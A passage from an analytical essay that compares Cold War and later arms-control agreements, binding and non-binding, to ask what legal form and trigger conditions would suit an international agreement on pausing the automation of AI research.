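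The treaties and the Vienna Document had a common setting. The CSCE follow-up meeting that ended in January 1989 mandated new talks on confidence-building, and its concluding document noted that the 23 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact would negotiate on conventional forces "within the framework of the CSCE process". Both negotiations opened in Vienna that March. Von Arx (2012), in *Recent Developments in the Field of Arms Control*, describes the resulting agreements as complementary and mutually reinforcing. But agreements can reinforce one another even if none of them caused the others.

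Inspection is the best argument that Stockholm helped lead to the CFE treaty. Between 1987 and 1990 the Soviet armed forces admitted foreign officers at short notice and found that they could still keep sensitive sites closed. The Soviet Union then accepted the more intrusive inspections that the CFE treaty required. Stockholm was not the only source of this experience, because the 1987 US–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles had also brought inspectors onto Soviet bases. The link to Open Skies is weaker. Stockholm allowed inspection from the air, but President Bush's 1989 Open Skies proposal revived an idea that President Eisenhower had put forward in 1955.

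The earlier history is evidence against a larger role for the Helsinki notices. NATO and the Warsaw Pact negotiated over troop cuts in Central Europe from 1973 until early 1989 without reaching a treaty. The notices were in operation for most of that time and did not break the deadlock. It broke after Gorbachev decided the Soviet Union could manage with smaller forces, and he announced large unilateral cuts in December 1988. His change of policy explains the Soviet concessions in both sets of talks more simply than the idea that one set of talks led to the other.

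The Vienna Document 1990 also could not have been a stepping stone to the CFE treaty, because negotiators finished both in the same week. The two texts cover many of the same weapons, and ideas could have passed between them in either direction. The Stockholm measures probably made the treaty's inspection system easier to design and less alarming to Soviet generals, but the treaty seems unlikely to have failed without those measures.

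There is also little sign that the Stockholm Document substituted for a treaty. The two alliances opened treaty talks less than three years after it was adopted. Its rules about exercises left most of the problem unsolved. Each side still had thousands of tanks in Europe, so a treaty remained well worth negotiating.

### The rule on unusual military activities

The Vienna Document 1990 introduced a rule that resembles a small triggered agreement. If a state's forces carry out an unusual, unscheduled and militarily significant activity away from their normal peacetime locations, any other participating state that expresses concern for its security may ask for an explanation. The state concerned must answer within 48 hours. A requesting state that is not satisfied with the answer may call a meeting with the other government alone or with all participants, and the meeting must take place within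 another 48 hours. A state that acts without delay can therefore bring a dispute before every participant in about four days.

This rule is triggered partly by the activity and partly by another state's worry about it. It requires states to explain and to meet, but not to withdraw troops. No arbiter rules on whether an activity is "unusual" or "militarily significant". The 1994 edition gave the matter to the Permanent Committee, the organisation's standing body of ambassadors, which would use its powers "to contribute to a solution". But that body decides by consensus, so the state under suspicion can block any decision against it.

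Ukraine invoked the rule in April 2021, when Russian forces were massing near its border, and Russia did not attend the meeting that followed. Later that month, Russia announced that the troops would return to their bases. Nothing suggests that Ukraine's request caused the announcement, and much of the equipment stayed behind.

The rules came under more strain in early 2022, when Russia cited the pandemic to refuse a Latvian inspection of its Bryansk and Smolensk regions arranged for 24 to 29 January. Latvia's defence minister, Artis Pabriks, called this "a poor excuse" and suspected that Russia was hiding the scale of its troop movements, according to the Wikipedia article *Vienna Document*. The Stockholm agreement had introduced inspections that states had no right to refuse, but the texts have always allowed for *force majeure*, meaning events beyond a state's control. The pandemic was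 a convenient reason to invoke this exception, although it had not stopped the military exercise.

Russian troops had arrived in Belarus for a joint exercise, and on 10 February Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania invoked the rule on unusual activities to ask Belarus for the numbers of troops and weapons. Ukraine sent its own request to Russia the next day, according to another copy of the *Vienna Document* article. Russia did not reply within the 48-hour deadline, and on 13 February Ukraine called for a meeting, eleven days before Russia invaded.

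The rule worked as a trigger in 2022. A single state could start the process without anyone's permission, and the deadline was short and exact enough to make clear which day Russia failed to comply. Other governments also learned something from Russia's silence, though less than they might have, because the United States had been publicly warning of an invasion for weeks. But the obligation failed, because Russia did not explain itself when an explanation mattered most, even though the rule required nothing more.

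A treaty would probably not have changed the outcome. The invasion violated the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, which was already legally binding on Russia. A government willing to break that ban was unlikely to answer Ukraine's questions just because a treaty required it. The rule on answering questions should work better between governments that want to avoid a misunderstanding, which is the situation its drafters had in mind. Two states racing to automate AI research would fall somewhere between these cases. Neither would be planning an invasion, but the one in the lead might prefer not to answer its rival's questions.

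### Did legal form affect survival?

In 1999 the non-binding Vienna Document was easier to revise than the CFE treaty. At a summit in Istanbul that November, governments completed a new edition of the document and signed a revision of the treaty. The new edition took effect within weeks. The treaty revision needed ratification, and NATO members delayed it because they wanted Russia to withdraw its forces from Georgia and Moldova first. The revision never entered into force, and Russia suspended its participation in the original treaty in December 2007.

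Revision of the Vienna Document had also stalled, for 11 years, until the 2011 edition. The OSCE presents that edition as proof that states could still negotiate politically binding commitments without linking them to other disputes, but they have not managed to do so since. A decade later, the OSCE's military forum considered reissuing the text. Russia, the United States, Britain, Canada, France and the European Union each attached a separate statement, according to the OSCE's *Journal of the 990th Special Plenary Meeting*, and the 2011 edition stayed in place. The PIR Center (2022), a Russian think tank, called the document one of the few remaining mechanisms of military cooperation in Europe and recommended reforms to it. By then, the Russian government had resisted a substantial update for years, arguing that it could not discuss greater openness while NATO pursued a policy of containing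 Russia.

The treaties lost their main parties during the same period. The United States left Open Skies in November 2020, accusing Russia of violations, and Russia left in December 2021. Other countries still fly under the treaty. Russia withdrew from the CFE treaty in November 2023, and the NATO members responded by suspending it. Russia has not formally renounced the Vienna Document, but has largely stopped carrying it out since invading Ukraine.

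So all three agreements lost most of their value in the same conflict, whatever their legal form. But three agreements with overlapping members and the same central dispute are too few to show that legal form never matters. The CFE treaty also led to the destruction of more than 50,000 heavy weapons while it was in operation, whereas no edition of the Vienna Document required states to give up any tanks.

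Legal form affected how states left. The CFE treaty requires 150 days' notice of withdrawal, and Open Skies requires six months. Russia and the United States gave that notice and waited for it to expire. Russia waited about 150 days even for its 2007 suspension, for which the CFE treaty has no procedure. Under the Vienna Document, Russia refused an inspection and let a 48-hour deadline pass. But Russia and the United States lost very little by waiting in these cases. A state asked to keep its largest AI training runs switched off for 150 days would have a much stronger reason not to wait.

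## Did US–Soviet political understandings produce binding risk-reduction agreements?

The Helsinki measures never became legally binding, but between 1963 and 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union concluded six agreements on preventing accidental war that bound both countries from the day they took effect. The United States concluded each as an executive agreement, which binds it internationally without a Senate vote. Only one of the six, the 1987 agreement on Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, clearly grew out of a political statement.

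| Agreement | What lay behind it | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline memorandum, June 1963 | slow messages in the Cuban missile crisis | keep a direct link between the two governments working |
| Accidents agreement, September 1971 | the SALT talks on strategic arms | guard against accidental launches; report unexplained nuclear incidents and some missile tests |
| Incidents-at-sea agreement, May 1972 | collisions and mock attacks at sea | keep ships and aircraft from endangering the other navy |
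| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, September 1987 | a proposal by two senators, taken up at the 1985 Geneva summit | run a centre in each capital and send notifications through it |
| Missile-launch notification, May 1988 | arms talks before the Moscow summit | give 24 hours' notice of every strategic ballistic missile launch |
| Dangerous military activities, June 1989 | talks between the two countries' senior officers | avoid straying across borders, hazardous use of lasers and interference with command networks |

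### Why most were binding from the start

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive. Eight months later their governments signed a memorandum of understanding that set up a teleprinter link, the hotline, and the crisis is enough to explain why. Under the memorandum's text, each government "shall" keep its end of the link working, although the title sounds non-binding.

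The 1971 accidents agreement came out of existing US–Soviet negotiations on binding limits for strategic weapons. It required each side to announce missile launches that would go beyond its own territory towards the other. The 1972 agreement added launches that might endanger ships or aircraft, and the 1988 agreement extended the requirement to all launches of land-based intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles. The rules became stricter over seventeen years, but each extension built on a text that was already binding.

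The 1989 agreement came from the two countries' armed forces. Their most senior officers, Admiral William Crowe and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, had agreed in 1988 to start talks. The agreement's aim, according to the preamble of the *Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1990), was to reduce "the possibility of incidents arising between their armed forces". The Soviet Union registered the text with the UN in May 1990, as the Charter requires for treaties.

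These governments probably agreed to be legally bound so easily because the duties were narrow and demanded little. A state testing a missile usually wants its rival to know that it is only a test, so it loses little by promising to say so. By using an executive agreement, the president also avoided a fight in the Senate. A duty to stop training AI models would be a heavier burden than a duty to announce missile tests.

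The 1973 agreement on preventing nuclear war fits the stepping-stone claim better. On 29 May 1972, four days after the incidents-at-sea agreement, Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed a political declaration called the Basic Principles of Relations. The binding agreement followed in June 1973, and in its preamble, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the two governments described it as "proceeding from" the Basic Principles. It also contained a trigger condition, which required them to consult urgently if relations appeared to involve a risk of nuclear conflict. The agreement added legal force, but it was only slightly more precise than the declaration and had no arbiter to decide when such a risk existed. During the Arab–Israeli war that October, the United States raised the alert level of its forces without consulting Moscow first.

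### How the incidents-at-sea agreement worked

In the late 1960s American and Soviet warships bumped one another, and aircraft from both sides made threatening passes. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. The negotiation took only two sessions of nine days. Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes this speed to the naval staffs, who conducted the talks away from political attention. Nixon's coming visit to Moscow also gave them a target date. Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, and it entered into force the same day.

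In the main dispute, Soviet negotiators wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft, while the Americans wanted general rules of conduct. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute explains that the Soviets gave way on the understanding that the two sides could return to the question. They never settled it, and in 2016 a former commander of Russia's Black Sea Fleet was still complaining that the agreement gave no distances.

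The Federation of American Scientists summarises the rules. Among other things:

- Ships must avoid collisions, keep out of the other side's formations and not manoeuvre in heavy sea traffic.
- A ship watching the other navy must stay far enough away not to endanger or embarrass the vessels it is watching.
- Ships must not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or shine lights on their bridges.
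- Aircraft must not make mock attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop dangerous objects near them.

The European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016) lists another provision, which bars ships from hindering vessels that are launching or landing aircraft or taking on supplies.

When ships manoeuvre near one another, their captains must use accepted international signals to show what they are about to do. They must also warn nearby vessels of submarine exercises. As a rule, governments give three to five days' notice of any action that might endanger ships or aircraft. After an incident, each side sends its account through the naval attaché in the other's capital, which keeps the complaint among naval officers.

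The two navies also meet every year to review incidents. The first meeting led to a binding protocol in May 1973 that banned simulated attacks on non-military ships. In 1980 the United States nearly postponed the meeting. Relations were already bad after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and it accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days against the USS *Harlan County*, which was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) recounts how a Pentagon legal adviser argued against postponement. He warned that Moscow might claim that Washington had breached the accord and that the two would have to renegotiate it, and he said the annual meeting was the proper place to seek redress. The delegation went to Moscow but declined the lavish social programme. The accord's legal force seems to have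 helped, because the adviser's warning about a breach would have carried less weight if the meeting had been only a courtesy.

### Did the number of incidents fall?

The agreement probably reduced incidents between the two navies. John Lehman, the US navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents had become far rarer than before the agreement, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A book review on the news site Khabarhub reports that Winkler's history shows a dramatic decline in their number and severity. These are broad judgements rather than yearly counts, and Lehman was speaking for only one of the navies.

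The agreement may not be the only reason incidents declined. The U.S. Naval Institute article, drawing on Winkler, traces the earlier incidents partly to the Soviet naval build-up and to the Vietnam War, which brought the two fleets close together. The war's end would have removed some of the friction even without the agreement. Better relations are a weaker explanation, since Lehman made his remark after several years of renewed hostility.

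The annual reviews provide more direct evidence. Lehman told reporters in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped". The US Navy also changed how its aircraft joined up on Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained.

Other governments copied the arrangement, and twelve NATO members, including the United States, eventually signed such agreements with the Soviet Union, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. The US–Soviet agreement has not stopped dangerous flying altogether. Two Russian attack aircraft made repeated low passes over the USS *Donald Cook* in April 2016, and in November 2017 a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft. The agreement sets no fixed distance, so each side can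 argue about whether such a pass broke the rules. That vagueness is tolerable when the remedy is a discussion at the next review, but it would be a serious fault in a trigger condition that started burdensome obligations.

### From the Geneva summit to the risk-reduction centres

The 1987 agreement began in the US Congress. Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner, who had signed the incidents-at-sea agreement as navy secretary, organised a bipartisan working group on nuclear risk. In 1982 they proposed "crisis control centers" in Washington and Moscow, according to the State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012). In its 1983 interim report, the group recommended a 24-hour watch on events that might lead to a nuclear incident. It also recommended that the centres keep the two sides in contact during nuclear terrorism and host talks on nuclear doctrine.

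In September 1983 the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, and later that month its warning system falsely reported five American missiles. In November Soviet officials feared that a NATO exercise might be cover for a real attack. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, credit the year's crises with adding momentum to the proposal in Washington. In 1984 Nunn and Warner sponsored a Senate resolution that urged Reagan to negotiate with Moscow on the centres.

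Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva on 19 and 20 November 1985. People remember the summit for the line in their joint statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The leaders also agreed to have experts study the proposed centres to reduce nuclear risk. This decision received much less attention, but it gave officials a specific proposal to work on.

Outside experts helped to make the proposal acceptable. In *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, Blechman and Krepon (1986) drew on a working group of practitioners and academics. They won the support of Nunn and Warner, who helped to persuade the Reagan administration. Blechman and Krepon called the centres a natural extension of the 1971 accidents agreement. They recommended that the centres start as a clearinghouse for information, including the notices that existing agreements required, and leave disputes to diplomats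 and the hotline. They noted that Soviet commentators doubted American motives, but they thought Moscow might still accept the centres if Washington eased Soviet fears of misuse and relations improved.

The State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* gives the dates of the steps that followed. Experts met informally in Geneva on 5–6 May and 25 August 1986. At their Reykjavik summit in October, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to open formal negotiations, which took place on 13 January and 3–4 May 1987. Secretary of State George Shultz and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze signed the agreement on 15 September 1987, 22 months after the Geneva summit, and it entered into force that day. The centres began operating on 1 April 1988.

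The result was narrower than the senators' plan. Some American commentators suspected that the Reagan administration had cut it back to limit the influence of Congress, but Gottemoeller and Zhukov cite CIA reports indicating that the Soviet side was responsible. The American delegation had suggested several roles for the centres, including sending notices of military exercises, while the Soviet delegation insisted on limiting them to nuclear matters. The final text required each government to run a centre and use it to send the missile-launch notices that the 1971 and 1972 agreements already required. It therefore created a new channel but required the governments to share very little new information.

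This is good evidence for the stepping-stone claim, because a sceptical government changed its position after leaders had ordered a joint study. But the Geneva statement may not have been essential. Gorbachev was improving relations on several fronts, and the two governments were also negotiating the treaty on intermediate-range missiles (INF). That treaty required a channel for notices, and by the end of 1988 the American centre had exchanged 1,800 messages with Moscow, almost all of them about the treaty. The two governments might have created something like the centres anyway, but the senators' proposal and the Geneva study meant that a channel was ready when the treaty required it.

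The centres later proved useful beyond their required work. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States used its centre to tell Moscow that its heightened military alert was not directed at Russia. In 1995, Norway told the Russian Foreign Ministry about a research rocket, but the notice never reached the military, and Russia put its strategic forces on high alert. Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that a message through the Russian centre would probably have prevented the scare, but they concede there is little public evidence on how far the centres have reduced the risk of accidental war.

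### The Geneva sentence after 1985

The preamble to the 1987 agreement repeats the sentence about nuclear war, but none of the agreement's obligations depend on it. In January 2022, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France repeated the sentence in a joint statement, reprinted in Últimas Noticias' *Rusia, China, EEUU, Gran Bretaña y Francia acuerdan evitar una guerra nuclear*. They also reaffirmed their existing disarmament obligations and their intention to guard against unauthorised launches, but set no new limits on weapons. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and New START, the last US–Russian treaty limiting strategic nuclear arms, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

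China endorsed the sentence in 2022, but four years later it still had no formal launch-notification agreement with the United States. The Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) attributes this to Chinese worries about operational security and intelligence gathering. China had made such an arrangement with Russia, and it notified the United States before testing an intercontinental missile over the Pacific in 2024. Its objection was therefore to a formal agreement with the United States, and endorsing the sentence did not remove that objection.

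On 19 November 2026, 41 years to the day after the Geneva summit opened, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and "reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In the same "Declaration toward Peace", they supported UN reform, announced plans to increase supplies of refined fuel, and told the International Criminal Court not to abuse its authority. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation but, as Hilotin (2026) points out in *'No winners in nuclear war'*, set no deadline or negotiating format and did not commit to a new treaty. The declaration does not mention AI. The United States and China had announced a separate channel for AI incidents in September.

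Putin told reporters afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with its decisions, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. In the Russian state agency's account, TASS's *Russia-US-China summit and Russia-US relations*, he said the three-way format "does not aim to subordinate anyone to our decisions". In that version, he may have been reassuring other countries rather than releasing the three signatories from their promises. He also said that agreements are better than none, even if states do not fully carry them out.

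There is no sign that the declaration displaced an arms treaty. Trump had wanted three-way talks on nuclear reductions since his first term, but China had consistently refused, saying its arsenal was much smaller than the other two. Daryl Kimball, director of the US-based Arms Control Association, welcomed the sentence but called for "action on disarmament diplomacy".

The three governments could still give their officials a task as specific as the one Reagan and Gorbachev set in 1985. A missile-launch notification agreement that included China would be an obvious candidate, since the 1988 text provides a model. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that working-level coordination would continue. The Geneva experts took more than five months to hold their first meeting, so the lack of an immediate negotiation is weak evidence about whether the dialogue will produce one.

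## Why did some non-binding texts become treaties while others stalled?

Washington and Moscow needed only each other's consent to set up the risk-reduction centres. Rules on nuclear accidents, chemicals, forests, cyberspace and new weapons usually need the consent of many governments. Of the seven non-binding cases in the table, two led to treaties and four have stalled. In the seventh, the American and Soviet presidents exchanged unilateral pledges because a treaty would have taken too long.

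| Non-binding text | What followed | Who wanted a treaty | Who resisted | Was the text an argument against a treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents, January 1985 | Early Notification Convention, September 1986 | some states before Chernobyl, nearly all after it | states that preferred guidelines, until Chernobyl | not after Chernobyl |
| Voluntary rules on trade in hazardous chemicals, 1985–1989 | Rotterdam Convention, September 1998 | importing developing countries, later the European Union | exporting countries and manufacturers, at first | to some extent: some exporters wanted to give the voluntary rules more time |
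| Forest Principles, June 1992 | another non-binding text, December 2007 | the United States, Canada and Western Europe; later Canada, the European Union and Malaysia | Malaysia, India and Brazil; later the United States and Brazil | yes: opponents wanted to carry out existing promises first |
| UN norms for states in cyberspace, July 2015 | a permanent UN forum, agreed in July 2025 | Russia and China | the United States and most of its allies | yes, repeatedly |
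| Guiding principles on autonomous weapons, November 2019 | a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument, November 2026 | about 100 states | Russia, the United States, Israel | less than existing humanitarian law was |
| Declarations on military AI, from February 2023 | more declarations, with fewer signatures | no organised group of states | nobody had a draft to resist | no clear instance |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, September 1991 to January 1992 | large withdrawals of weapons, no treaty | neither president at the time; later the US Senate | Russia, later | partly: Russia pointed to the cuts it had already made |

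### Nuclear accidents and hazardous chemicals

After a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began to discuss whether states should have to warn one another of accidents. A treaty did not attract enough support, so the agency's experts wrote guidelines on which events governments should report and what information they should give. The IAEA published the guidelines in January 1985.

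On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. On 5 May the leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, called for a convention on reporting accidents, and on 14 May Gorbachev proposed an international warning system. Government experts started work on 21 July and agreed on a draft in under four weeks. States began signing the Early Notification Convention on 26 September, five months after the explosion, and it entered into force a month later.

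The convention is a small triggered agreement. Its main duty applies only when an accident releases radioactive material that crosses or may cross a border and could matter for another country's safety. The state where the accident happened must then notify the countries at risk "forthwith" and tell them the time, place and nature of the accident. That state also makes the first judgement about whether the release is serious enough, since the convention has no arbiter and does not define how much radiation counts. Making the rules legally binding therefore did not make the trigger condition more precise.

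The chemicals treaty took much longer. In 1985 the UN's food agency adopted a voluntary code on pesticides, and in 1987 the UN's environment programme added guidelines on chemicals in general. Many importing countries wanted a procedure called prior informed consent, under which exporters do not ship a listed chemical to a country whose government has refused it. Exporting governments and manufacturers opposed the procedure and kept it out of the 1985 code, but both agencies adopted it in 1989.

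Governments then ran the procedure voluntarily for almost a decade. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, they set a goal of making it binding by 2000. Formal talks opened in March 1996 and took two years. The resulting Rotterdam Convention started with the 27 chemicals already on the voluntary list.

Of the seven cases, this one best supports the stepping-stone claim. Exporters that had opposed the procedure dropped their objections after trying it, and the negotiators reused its list and its network of national offices. Self-interest also played a part. The European Union had required its own exporters to follow the procedure since 1992, so a treaty added little to their burden and placed the same burden on their competitors. But the European rule was copied from the voluntary one, so even this motive can be traced partly to the non-binding text.

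The treaty gave the procedure legal force but made it harder to list a chemical. Under the voluntary procedure, a ban by a single government could be enough to put a chemical forward. The treaty requires bans or severe restrictions in two regions of the world, then a review by an expert committee, and finally the agreement of all the parties. Since 2006 a small group of countries, including Russia and Kazakhstan, has repeatedly blocked the listing of chrysotile asbestos, although the experts found that it met the criteria. An AI agreement with the same design would let a state veto the finding that required it to stop its training runs.

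### Forests and cyberspace

The Forest Principles came out of a failed attempt to write a treaty. In July 1990 the G7 leaders called for a forest convention by 1992. Malaysia, India and other developing countries objected that rich countries had cleared their own forests and now wanted to control everyone else's without paying for it. At Rio, governments settled for a text whose official title begins "Non-Legally Binding Authoritative Statement of Principles".

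By the late 1990s some of the main governments had changed sides, with Malaysia now supporting a convention and the United States opposing one. Many environmental groups also opposed a convention, fearing that a weak treaty would make logging look respectable. Opponents argued that governments should first carry out what they had already agreed. A series of UN forums followed, and in 2007 the General Assembly adopted another non-binding instrument. The 1992 text can't have displaced a treaty at Rio, since the treaty had already failed. It may have made it easier for governments to refuse a treaty later, but those that refused had other reasons, including the cost.

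The cyber norms are better evidence of substitution. In July 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for states, such as not damaging one another's critical infrastructure or attacking the teams that respond to computer emergencies. Russia and China had been promoting a code of conduct since 2011, and Russia later proposed a full treaty. The United States and its allies replied that existing international law and the eleven norms were enough, and that states should follow these before negotiating anything new.

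However, Western governments had opposed a treaty well before 2015. They suspected that Russia and China, which speak of "information security", would use one to justify censorship. The norms gave them a better argument against a treaty. They also had reason to doubt that Russia would comply with one. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

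The same governments did conclude a convention on cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. That treaty mostly requires states to help one another pursue criminals. The 2015 norms would restrain the states' own intelligence services and armed forces, which is harder to promise.

### Autonomous weapons: from "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Since 2014, states have met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to discuss autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control. The 1980 treaty restricts weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately, and each of its five protocols covers one category. In 2019 its members endorsed eleven guiding principles. These affirmed that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them, but did not define the weapons or prohibit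 any.

In September 2026 an expert group gave the members more than principles to work from by agreeing on a "set of elements" for a possible instrument. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed using it to negotiate a protocol, with 25 days of talks in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). A Peruvian ambassador due to chair one of the conference's committees suggested a slower timetable, with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, and 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

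The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. It ended early on Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The wording weakened in stages, which Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, delegations had proposed "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol".
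3. On Friday afternoon, a new draft offered a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law.
4. At around 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Government experts now have two years to write the instrument on autonomous weapons. They may also recommend its legal form, including a binding protocol, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). In the same article, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding text was "still open". UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear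 and immediate mandate to negotiate one.

Accounts differ on who was responsible for weakening the text. Løvold, who works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) also names Israel among the opponents. Diplomats quoted in Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on *The Guardian*'s coverage, accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but said the Americans had sought a text everyone could accept. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* paraphrases the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, as saying only that "some delegations" had objected to the word "negotiate".

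Russia may not have been the only obstacle to a treaty that included the main arms producers. Antena 3 lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement, although it also describes European and NATO states as open to a protocol. China was among those willing to consider one. That same week, the United States said Trump and Xi had discussed human control over autonomous weapons, but it remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty.

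The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of 128 countries can block a proposal (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). But the members banned blinding laser weapons under the same rule in 1995, after the United States had dropped its opposition. Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate outside the convention, as they did to ban cluster munitions in 2008. The resulting treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and Russia and the United States probably wouldn't join. This would be a poor model for an agreement on AI research automation, since a pause that left out the leading AI country would have little effect.

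The 2019 principles do not seem to have taken the place of a treaty. Opponents relied more on the argument that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, and in 2021 the United States proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead. Supporters kept asking for a treaty and won large majorities at the UN. The principles helped officials produce more detailed wording, and the 2026 decision was the first time the members had agreed to write an instrument. But after twelve years of talks, the same governments can still veto its adoption as a protocol.

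### Military AI: three summits, fewer signatures

The CCW covers only weapons, so it leaves out AI that armies use for planning, intelligence or logistics. Governments have addressed these uses at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which have produced only non-binding texts.

| Summit | Governments endorsing the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | about 60 | yes | yes |
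| Seoul, September 2024 | about 60 | yes | no |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | no | no |

The first text committed its signatories to very little. Natorski quotes, for example, its prediction that AI "will drastically impact the future of military operations", which requires no action. The later texts added more practical points, such as testing systems and keeping humans responsible for decisions. This greater precision may have discouraged some states from signing, but the change of US administration in January 2025 is a simpler explanation for why the United States did not sign.

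The United States also launched its own political declaration on military AI in February 2023, and almost 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the record of a workshop organised by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, suggests adding practical measures to commitments of this kind, such as hotlines and sharing information about incidents. It argues that such measures can "start small" and later become formal rules. The REAIM texts also started small, but after three years they have fewer supporters and no treaty draft. They have hardly displaced a treaty either, because no group of states was trying to write one on military AI as a whole.

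### The 1991 nuclear pledges

The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives required more of governments than any other text in the table. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners briefly detained Gorbachev in a failed coup, and American officials worried about who would control thousands of small nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union broke up. The START treaty, signed that July, had taken the two countries nine years to negotiate, so President George H. W. Bush decided not to wait for another treaty.

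On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy all its overseas nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, about 2,000 weapons. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for use in battle, from its surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev replied eight days later with similar promises, which also covered nuclear mines. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, took over the pledges and extended them in January 1992.

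Both sides withdrew huge numbers of weapons. Western estimates put the Soviet tactical stockpile in 1991 at between 12,000 and 22,000 warheads, while American estimates for Russia in the early 2020s were between 1,000 and 2,000. The first range is so wide because nobody could verify the stockpile. The pledges did not provide for data exchanges or inspections, so neither government could count the other's stored warheads or watch them being dismantled. In 2004 a US official said that Russia had not entirely kept its promises about its ground forces. The Russian foreign ministry replied that these were gestures of goodwill rather than obligations.

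Attempts to follow the pledges with a treaty failed. When the Senate approved New START in 2010, it asked the president to seek talks on tactical nuclear weapons, but Russia would not discuss them while American nuclear bombs remained in Europe. The pledges may have contributed by removing the most urgent danger, which left less to negotiate for. Russia's military weakness after 1991 is probably a better explanation, because its remaining tactical weapons compensated for a smaller army.

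### When a shock helps

Three Mile Island led only to guidelines, but Chernobyl, the same general kind of accident, made a treaty possible within months. Little radiation escaped at Three Mile Island, and no other country was in danger. Chernobyl's fallout reached much of Europe while the Soviet government kept quiet, so it was clear that earlier notice would have helped. A duty to give notice also placed little burden on states. The Soviet government, which the accident had embarrassed most, had the most reason to resist a treaty, but its new leader wanted to repair its reputation, so it became a sponsor.

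A non-binding text can become a treaty without a shock, as the Rotterdam Convention shows. The closest candidate for a shock was the gas leak at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people in December 1984. The leak may have added urgency to the voluntary code of 1985, but governments adopted the treaty almost fourteen years after Bhopal.

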